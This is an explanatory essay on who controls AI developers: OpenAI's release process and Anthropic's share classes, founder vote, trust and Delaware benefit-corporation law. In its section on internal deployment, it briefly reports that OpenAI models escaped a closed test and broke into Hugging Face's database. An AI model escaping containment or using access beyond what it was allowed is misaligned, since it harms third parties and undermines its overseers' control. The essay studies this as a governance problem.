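# How closed groups exclude outside stakeholders from governance of AI developers

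## Who decides at an AI developer, and who is left out?

An AI developer's governance is the set of rules, contracts and habits that determine who decides how the company trains, uses and releases its models. At the leading developers, a small number of founders, directors and trustees make these decisions. A developer's controlling group is the people who together can choose its board members or decide its shareholder votes. Outside stakeholders are everyone else these decisions affect, including users, the public, most employees, small investors and governments.

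The two companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has not listed its shares on a stock exchange, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an offering that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh more than profit. Despite the name, the Delaware statute that governs PBCs gives the public almost no power over them.

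### One release decision, from the staff upwards

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra, and someone had to decide whether to release it to customers. Astra's test results were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI calls a model "critical" if it can find unknown flaws in secure software by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

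At OpenAI, deciding whether a model is safe enough to release starts with the staff who test it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, a panel of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management approves or rejects the recommendation. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the final decision on whether a model is safe enough belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate. However, the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, can overrule him by requiring more safeguards or halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own thresholds.

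OpenAI went on to launch Astra. By November it was holding back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI and its nonprofit parent had a vote on either decision. The steps may change, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

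The company also decides how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, classifies a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. If it judges that risk acceptable, it records a justification and may approve the model for internal use and release. It "may" ask outside experts and other stakeholders for their views, but it doesn't promise to ask the people who would bear the risk.

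A model can also hurt people before its release. Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, before or without public release. OpenAI defines it more narrowly, as employees using models for practical work. It treats training and testing models in closed environments as a separate research stage, and requires a safety review between stages. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a closed test and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. The test counted as research under OpenAI's definitions, but it still harmed a company that had no part in it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the event to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were never passengers.

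Who decides on releases at Anthropic is less clear. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

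### From the board to whoever elects it

The board of directors oversees the company and can dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors. How much each shareholder's vote counts depends on the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state (in Delaware, the "certificate of incorporation"). A charter can create several classes of shares with different voting and economic rights.

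Anthropic has five classes of shares. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together hold 49.9% of the vote on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven founders hold the other 50.1% through a single share that always carries that percentage. Neither vote decides most of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

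A majority of Anthropic's seven founders decides how the founders vote as a group, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can fill the three remaining board seats. The trust is meant to have five members, and when it does, twelve people decide who sits on the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. They influence any particular release only indirectly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive and has to act through the directors it elects. At OpenAI, the nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director of the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board.

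Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is an obligation to act on their behalf with care and loyalty. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the company's interest, and leaves their decision alone unless a challenger can show otherwise. Directors therefore do not breach their duty merely because a release turns out badly.

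Legal control can still fail in practice. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. None of them could outvote the board, but they could withdraw money or labor. The general public can't do either, so its formal powers matter more.

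### Five kinds of power an outsider can hold

An outsider might hold any of these powers over a developer's decisions:

- The power to know: to obtain information about a model, its risks or the company's conduct that the company would otherwise keep to itself.
- The power to be heard: to put a view to the decision-makers before they decide, though they remain free to ignore it.
- The power to choose the decision-makers: to elect, appoint or remove directors, or the people who elect directors.
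- The power to block: to stop or delay a decision that the management wants to take.
- The power to enforce: to make the company keep a promise by taking it to court. This requires standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim.

People can have access to information or a vote without being able to decide the outcome. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators access to unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Finding that a model is dangerous would not in itself entitle those evaluators to stop its release. Similarly, buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares can vote on some directors but can never outvote the founders.

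A lack of information also weakens the other powers. When California sued OpenAI that month over the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta complained that nobody knew the true extent of the company's violations because it had not been open about them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The violations are still only alleged. But if a state with investigators and subpoenas has trouble finding out what a developer has done, a private claimant will have more trouble.

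### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an open law casebook. Under section 102 of the Delaware Code, an ordinary company's charter can give its purpose as any lawful activity. A PBC must also name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the company's structure as its outside counsel.

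The rules themselves are short. Under section 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of people, communities or interests other than shareholders as such. That is broad enough for almost any purpose. Section 365(a) then obliges the board to run the company in a way that balances three things:

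- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute does not specify how much weight each interest must get, so a board could give a little weight to the safety of strangers and a great deal to revenue, and still claim to have balanced them.

Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the stated public benefit or because the company's conduct materially affects that person's interests. The directors must still take such people into account. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the PBC form makes it lawful to balance public interests against shareholder value but does not make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders. The company gives this as a reason for creating its trust.

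The same subsection sets a low bar for the balancing. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This puts a standard close to the business judgment rule into statute. A developer that has test results, an advisory panel's recommendation and a written justification on file can easily show that its directors were informed, so its safety records also serve as a legal defense.

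Under section 365(c), owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would under ordinary company law. Daniela Amodei, who chairs Anthropic's board, holds shares worth more than $20 billion at the first day's closing price, and that alone would not give her a conflict. If a director has no conflict, failing to balance interests as the law requires does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let companies shield directors from damages and cover their legal costs, unless the charter provides otherwise.

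Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the company's objectives for the public benefit and for the people it affects, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of it. The board sets both the objectives and the standards. The company may publish the statement or seek certification from a third party, but the law doesn't require either. The other provisions do little for outsiders. Section 363 bars mergers between a PBC and a nonprofit without shares, section 364 requires share certificates to show the company's PBC status, and section 368 leaves the law for other companies unchanged.

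### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders who own enough stock can enforce the balancing duty. According to H2O, shareholders in an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf. In a PBC, Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the PBC is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

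The listing rule makes a large difference at this scale. OpenAI is unlisted and is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two percent of that is $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the business, clears the threshold, but it can already remove the directors whose conduct it would be suing over. Anthropic was in much the same position before its listing. Since 19 November 2026, about 20,600 Anthropic shares, or roughly 0.00015% of the company, have been enough at that day's closing price of $97.17. A thousand people with $2,000 each could pool their holdings and qualify to sue, though going public gave small investors almost no say in who runs Anthropic.

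Suppose a new model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors had to weigh the hospital's interests before releasing the model, because their conduct materially affects it. But the hospital, like anyone else without shares, cannot sue over how they did so. Buying shares after the attack would not help, because section 327 of the Delaware code reserves derivative suits for people who held shares at the time of the disputed decision. If a long-standing shareholder sued on the company's behalf and won, any damages would go to the company, not to the hospital.

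The hospital would have to rely on other laws, as others already have. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reported that California's suit relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and seeks a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Eight other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT users, and more than 30 private suits have been filed over a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. These cases could matter a great deal, but none depends on OpenAI being a PBC. The plaintiffs must prove a wrong under some other law, generally after the damage is done.

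### Why outsiders want a say, and why insiders refuse

The main argument for giving outsiders a say is that they bear risks they never accepted. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test that breached it. According to KSL, Anthropic has warned that its own technology could kill up to 8 billion people. Many other industries endanger bystanders without giving them a vote, but society relies on regulation and damages to limit those dangers. Both safeguards are weaker for AI. Damages are little use after a catastrophe, and according to Morley and colleagues in 2023, Anthropic's founders believed that AI companies did not yet face the outside laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies.

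There are reasons to keep decisions within a closed group. The people who build a model usually understand it best, and Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing. Insiders can also act quickly. Transformer reported that OpenAI withdrew a misbehaving internal model in 2026 although no law required it to, but did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident. Some secrecy is also necessary because details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker.

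Another reason for closed control is to protect the company's mission. Anthropic's structure protects its leaders from shareholders who might press for profit over safety, and the company warns investors that this may cost them money. I think this is the most serious of the reasons, but it concerns the influence of investors, not of other outside stakeholders.

The argument against giving control of the company to people who want faster releases applies less to people whom a release might harm, because they have less reason to push for speed. Excluding them therefore has to rest on the other grounds: that they know too little, would take too long or could not keep a secret.

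## How do founders keep control after selling most of the shares?

When a company sells new shares to raise money, its founders own a smaller part of it. If each share has one vote, founders who own less than half can lose a shareholder vote. Anthropic's seven founders own much less than half. After the listing, each had about 3.2% of the Class A shares, according to Financial Express, or roughly 22% between them. Yet when most of the seven agree, nobody can outvote them on general matters, because Anthropic's charter separates votes from ownership.

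Many other companies also have more than one class of shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. The method founders choose determines how much of the company they can sell or give away before they lose control.

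### Ten votes per share

Founders can keep shares that carry extra votes, often ten each, and sell shares with one vote each to the public. This is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own AI models.

Say the founders own a fraction f of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. Then:

founders' share of the votes = 10f / (10f + 1 − f)

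When founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own a fraction f of the shares have more than half the votes if 10f is greater than 1 − f. This happens once f exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. In a company with 100 shares, a founder with ten of them casts 100 votes against 90 for everyone else.

Zuckerberg is well above that threshold. On 1 October 2026 he owned 13.4% of Meta and had about 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. He can outvote all the other shareholders combined, so a shareholder proposal to phase out the extra votes cannot pass unless he votes for it. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes one such proposal, which asked the board to phase them out within seven years or another period that the board could justify.

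A founder's majority built on ten-vote shares shrinks whenever the company issues more one-vote shares. It also shrinks when the founder sells, since ten-vote shares usually become one-vote shares when sold. In April 2026 Meta had 2,196 million Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The company could therefore issue about 1.2 billion more Class A shares before Zuckerberg's votes fell to half of the total, or he could sell about 110 million Class B shares, roughly a third of his holding.

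### Shares with no votes

A company can avoid this dilution by selling shares that carry no votes. In October 2026 Meta announced a new non-voting Class C, and planned to give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they held. It could then sell more Class C shares to pay for data centers and chips without reducing anyone's votes. Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital investment in 2026.

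Zuckerberg would receive about 342 million Class C shares under the plan. If he sold all of them, his stake would fall by half, to about 6.7%, but he would keep the same 60.6% of the votes. With ten-vote shares alone, he would need a 9.1% stake to control half the votes. Under a separate agreement, he and anyone he may transfer shares to could freely sell only 20% of their Class C shares at first. Restrictions on the rest are meant to stop him from cashing out while keeping all his influence.

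A special committee of Meta's board proposed "sunset" terms, which end a founder's extra votes after a certain event or date, CNA reported. Zuckerberg's Class B shares would have become ordinary shares if he died, became disabled, left the company or gave up much of his stake. He indicated that he would not support any such terms, or any large sale of shares that reduced his control. The committee could not adopt limits on his power without his agreement.

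Union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in Delaware, claiming that the plan would let him sell billions of dollars of shares while securing his control, according to Rutz (2026), in *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reported that Meta then agreed not to issue Class C shares until after the trial, which starts on 19 April 2027. This also delays a planned $60 billion share sale. The lawsuit has stopped the plan for at least five months, which shareholders could not have done by voting against Zuckerberg's wishes.

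Google's precedent suggests that this may not last. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold ten-vote shares, and in 2012 the company announced its own class of non-voting shares. Shareholders sued, and Google settled in 2013 by promising to compensate holders of the new shares if their price fell more than 1% below that of the voting shares over the first year. Google, whose parent company is now Alphabet, issued the shares in 2014, and the founders kept control.

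SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public before Anthropic, and its offering concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic divides control among seven people, so the rules for settling their disagreements matter.

### A share that always carries 50.1%

Anthropic's founders each own a fairly small, roughly equal stake in the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that this was part of the reason for giving them extra votes. Without those votes, the founders would have had limited influence once the public could buy shares.

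Anthropic's founders hold a single fixed-vote share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many other shares the company issues. They also own a fraction f of the Class A shares, which brings their total vote to 50.1% + 49.9% × f. The table compares this arrangement with shares that carry ten votes each.

| Founders' part of the voting shares | Their votes with ten-vote shares | Their votes with one-vote shares and a fixed 50.1% share |
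|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.9% | 51.1% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 52.6% |
| 9.1% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 60.1% |

A fixed-vote share gives founders less power than ten-vote shares while they own a lot of the company, but more once they own little. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, and their fixed-vote Class F share lets them do this and keep a majority of the votes. They now hold 22% of the Class A shares and about 61% of all votes. If they give away four-fifths of those shares, they will have about 52% of the votes. With ten-vote shares that lost their extra votes when given away, they would have started with about 74% and ended with about 32%.

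Founders can sometimes give shares away and keep the votes attached to them. Financial Express reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can still vote about 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds, under permissions that the funds cannot revoke.

New shares dilute only the other shareholders' votes. A pension fund with 1% of the Class A shares has about 0.5% of the general vote. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the fund would have about 0.25%, and the Class F share would still carry 50.1%. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the founders' voting rights do not depend on their economic stake, and said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies.

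Anthropic added the founders' Class F share late in drafting its prospectus. In the first of seven drafts, control rested with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to a deal lawyer's comparison of the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

### Anthropic's five classes

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, and Lichtenberg both set out what each class of shares does:

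| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
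| E | Employees | None of any significance | Only on certain specified protections |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |

Class N shares let a company raise large sums without giving up votes. The Legal 500 reported that Google agreed to provide $30 billion and the chipmaker Broadcom $42 billion by buying Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, while regulators were still reviewing the prospectus. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares and gain a vote. Such sales don't reduce the founders' voting power, because the buyer only gets part of the 49.9% of the vote that all Class A holders share.

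Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company. These shares carry no votes, so neither the fund nor anyone it supports gets a say in how the company is run.

Class E gives employees a limited vote. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, employees' votes matter mainly when they side with the founders. Employees who opposed the founders on a general matter would have only the votes from their own Class A shares.

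### How seven people cast one vote

Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the Class F share, according to Financial Express. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the share's use, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, and outvote the other three founders and every other shareholder combined. Protos also noted that Benjamin Mann is not a member of the LLC, although Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

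If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes would split the same way, and the proposal would pass by the same margin as it would without them. The Legal 500's lawyer described this as giving the tie-breaker to the public. That slightly overstates the public's role, because the founders own about 22% of the Class A shares.

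Deadlock should also be rare, because seven people voting yes or no cannot tie unless somebody abstains. It is more likely when the founders are choosing among several candidates, or when a departure has left an even number of them.

A founder can lose membership in the group that holds the controlling vote by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on an early copy of the prospectus. The limit on selling is loose, as Lichtenberg reports that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over that vote.

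As founders leave, fewer people make up a majority. Three are enough when five founders remain, and once only three remain, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The Class F share lapses only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. In the copy that Reuters saw, the count included the founders "or their successors", so the share could outlast the original group.

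The share does not expire after a set number of years. Still, Anthropic's terms are stricter than Meta's in one way. A founder who leaves Anthropic can lose their part in the controlling vote, whereas Zuckerberg refused a rule that would have ended his extra votes if he left Meta.

Even when they vote together, the founders can use this share to fill only three board seats, two of which Dario and Daniela Amodei hold. They cannot use it to choose the trust's four directors.

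### Exemptions and staggered boards

Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have mostly independent directors, and to let independent people choose new directors and set executives' pay. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, may skip these rules. On Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, a controlled company must still have an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

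Anthropic uses the exemption. Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on the nominating and corporate governance committee, KSL reported. Without the exemption, that committee would have to be independent. An independent committee would keep executives from helping to choose the people who supervise them, though it still would not represent the public.

KSL and UA.News attribute Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power to elect most directors. The Legal 500's lawyer attributes it to the Class F share instead, and notes that Anthropic issued that share just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply from the start. The trust's share has no expiry date, so if it is enough to make Anthropic a controlled company, the exemptions could continue long after the founders have lost their special vote.

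Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will have a staggered board, according to KSL. It will divide its directors into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, whereas most large American companies elect all their directors every year. Somebody who buys most of the voting shares in a company with a staggered board usually has to win two annual elections to replace a majority of the directors. At Anthropic even that would not be enough, since the trust would still choose four of the seven. The staggered board would delay shareholders in filling the few seats that the founders no longer controlled.

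This rule protects the company from a hostile takeover, and Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into the hands of authoritarian governments or criminals. But the rule protects a poorly performing board equally well.

### Limits on shareholders' lawsuits

Investors who can't win a vote may still sue, so founders have reason to make lawsuits harder. One way is to settle who has control before the public can buy shares. The Legal 500's lawyer advises founders to do this and to disclose it clearly, because investors then factor it into the price they pay. Investors who knew the terms when they bought will find it hard to complain about them later. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to strengthen their control seven years after it went public and ended up in a Delaware court. The same lawyer expects Zuckerberg to do better in his case, since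 Meta's charter already gives him a majority of the votes.

A company can also move to a state with different rules. In October 2026, Atlas Energy Solutions, an oilfield supplier, asked its shareholders to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, citing the risk of litigation and a $250,000 annual tax. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, 3% would be $45 billion of shares. In Delaware, owning $2 million of shares is enough to sue over Anthropic's balancing duty.

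The difference would be enormous for small investors but would mean nothing to a person without shares.

### Do founder-controlled companies do better?

Since 1980, technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, according to figures from Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Technology companies with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that extra votes for founders usually ruin young companies.

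It does not prove that the extra votes caused the success. Founders with an unusually promising company can demand more from investors, so the strongest companies may be the ones whose founders keep control. Three years is also a short time. A founder who was the best person to run a company at its listing may be a poor choice fifteen years later, and Anthropic's Class F share has no time limit. Finally, stock returns measure only what shareholders gained, so a company could produce excellent returns by releasing dangerous models early, as long as the harm fell on other people.

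### Does protection from investors make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that its founders need protection from investors to make decisions that cost money, and it has already made some decisions of this kind. According to The Straits Times, the company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and has chosen not to develop image or video generators so that it can use its computing power for research and safety.

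These examples make the concern plausible. A shareholder who cares only about next year's profits would probably want Anthropic to sell image generation and make its best model available to everyone. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 showed that investors will put heavy pressure on a company when a decision threatens the value of their shares.

But Anthropic made those choices before it had a Class F share, when the trust already existed and the company was not yet publicly traded. Listing may well increase the pressure, but even without the Class F share, the trust would elect four of the seven directors. Public shareholders could elect only a minority of the board, even if they all wanted faster releases. Under Delaware law, they also could not merge the company or amend its charter unless the board acted first. The Class F share gives the founders control of the other three seats,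 shareholder proposals and the shareholders' vote on a sale. It can also protect them from the trust, because they could vote down a merger that the trust's directors had approved. Anthropic's general argument for insulation is therefore stronger than its argument for this particular share.

Investors sometimes push for more safety than a founder wants. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted them, and the founder's votes protected him. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Nobody can know whether an earlier vote would have prevented the harm. The same conflict could arise at Anthropic if its founders became careless and its shareholders began to fear lawsuits or a disaster.

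Each founder also has a financial stake, worth about $23 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. After giving away 80%, each would still have more than $4 billion. The gifts would give the founders less reason to put revenue first, but the founders would also have less to lose from a bad decision and the same power to make it.

No class of shares can protect Anthropic from its competitors either. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He notes that Anthropic will not slow its development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI faster. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so whoever holds the votes, the company will have to earn or raise most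 of the money for those commitments.

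## Does Anthropic's trust give outsiders a say?

Four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the founders' special share cannot fill them. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 because it expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public badly. It explained the problem in terms of externalities, the effects, good or bad, of a deal on people who never agreed to it. Customers who dislike the terms for using Claude can bargain or leave, but a hospital that criminals attack with Claude's help may have no contract with Anthropic and therefore no leverage.

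The trust is meant to give some of the shareholders' power over directors to people with no money at stake. Those directors matter more because people harmed by AI may not be compensated. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

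### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts have beneficiaries. A trustee might manage money for a child, and the child can go to court if the trustee neglects the job. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware allows, in which the trustees pursue a stated aim instead of serving particular people. Its aim mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic combines profit with developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and with the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

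Those people have no claim on the trustees, though. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. The hospital, which is neither, cannot sue the directors for ignoring its interests or the trustees for choosing directors who ignore them.

A trust for the benefit of humanity would have about eight billion beneficiaries with conflicting interests, and courts could hardly hear them all. That is a practical reason to avoid having beneficiaries, but Anthropic could still have looked for an enforcer outside the company and its investors, such as a consumer group or a public official.

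The trustees' power over the board comes from their single Class T share. The trust held 1,000 of these shares until Anthropic merged them into one in September 2026. The voting trustees make the decisions. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, but its narrow role is to keep the trust under Delaware law.

### From one director to four

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic redesigned it in the meantime. The redesigned trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

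The company said it delayed because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an untested structure and thought a young company often works best with few people to satisfy. It expected outside checks to matter more as its effects on society grew.

The trust elects four directors to Anthropic's seven-seat board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of the charter that Anthropic amended in September. Most accounts give the same number, but some give three, which was the final number in the 2023 design, when the board had five seats. The prospectus also supports four. NDTV Profit reported that it gives the trust's directors a majority of the authorized seats, which requires at least four of the seven.

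The trust's appointees first formed a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the company announced that the trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. He joined Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps. But Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October.

His departure left six directors: three trust appointees, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares had elected. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the trust's appointees had opposed a release that autumn and the other three directors had supported it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie to approve it. He would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal.

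For more than four months, the trust was entitled to a majority it did not have. The trustees may have been searching carefully for the right person, but during that time Anthropic was preparing to go public and rewriting its charter, and outsiders who were relying on the trust had no way to hurry the trustees.

When Anthropic created the trust, it also created a board seat for its newer investors to fill, which Razavi appears to have held. Investors have lost the right to fill that seat. Since the listing, the founders' votes have decided who fills every seat that the trust does not.

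### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year:

- Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute;
- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity;
- Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group;
- Zach Robinson, who was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity.

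The board looked for trustees with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Those qualifications are sensible, but they do not make a trustee the representative of any particular group, and none of the five needed the support of users, workers or the public to get the job.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their colleagues and successors. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way a nonprofit hospital's directors choose new directors. Before appointing someone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Neither can veto a candidate under this rule, but the chief executive gets a hearing on who will choose most of the people who supervise him, and the public does not.

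The short terms are meant to make trustees accountable to one another, which could help or hurt outsiders. Trustees who worry about safety could decline to re-elect a colleague who has grown too close to the company, but a complacent majority could just as easily drop the one member who keeps asking awkward questions.

Shah was still chairing the trust in October 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. International Business Times describes a body of five trustees, but Financial Express says only that the trust is "intended to have five", so some seats may be vacant. Any vacancy leaves fewer people to choose the majority of Anthropic's board.

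### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trustees hold, in some form, four of the five powers an outsider might want, but the trust gives the public none of them.

| Power | Trustees | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Can request information from Anthropic, with some exceptions | No right to information from the trust |
| To be heard | Advise the board and the company's leaders | No right to a hearing |
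| To choose the decision-makers | Elect and remove four of seven directors, and elect new trustees | No vote |
| To block | No direct veto, but advance notice of certain major actions | None |
| To enforce | Can replace directors who neglect the company's purpose | Cannot enforce the trust |

Trustees have the right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information, or when the cost would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than the benefit.

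Anthropic must also warn the trust before taking certain steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning gives trustees time to ask their directors to stop the plan, but it does not let trustees stop it themselves.

Popular AI reported that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could advise against it. If management went ahead anyway, the trustees could press the directors they had elected to intervene, and replace them if they refused. The new majority could then halt the release or dismiss the chief executive. This could take weeks, and the company might release the model in the meantime.

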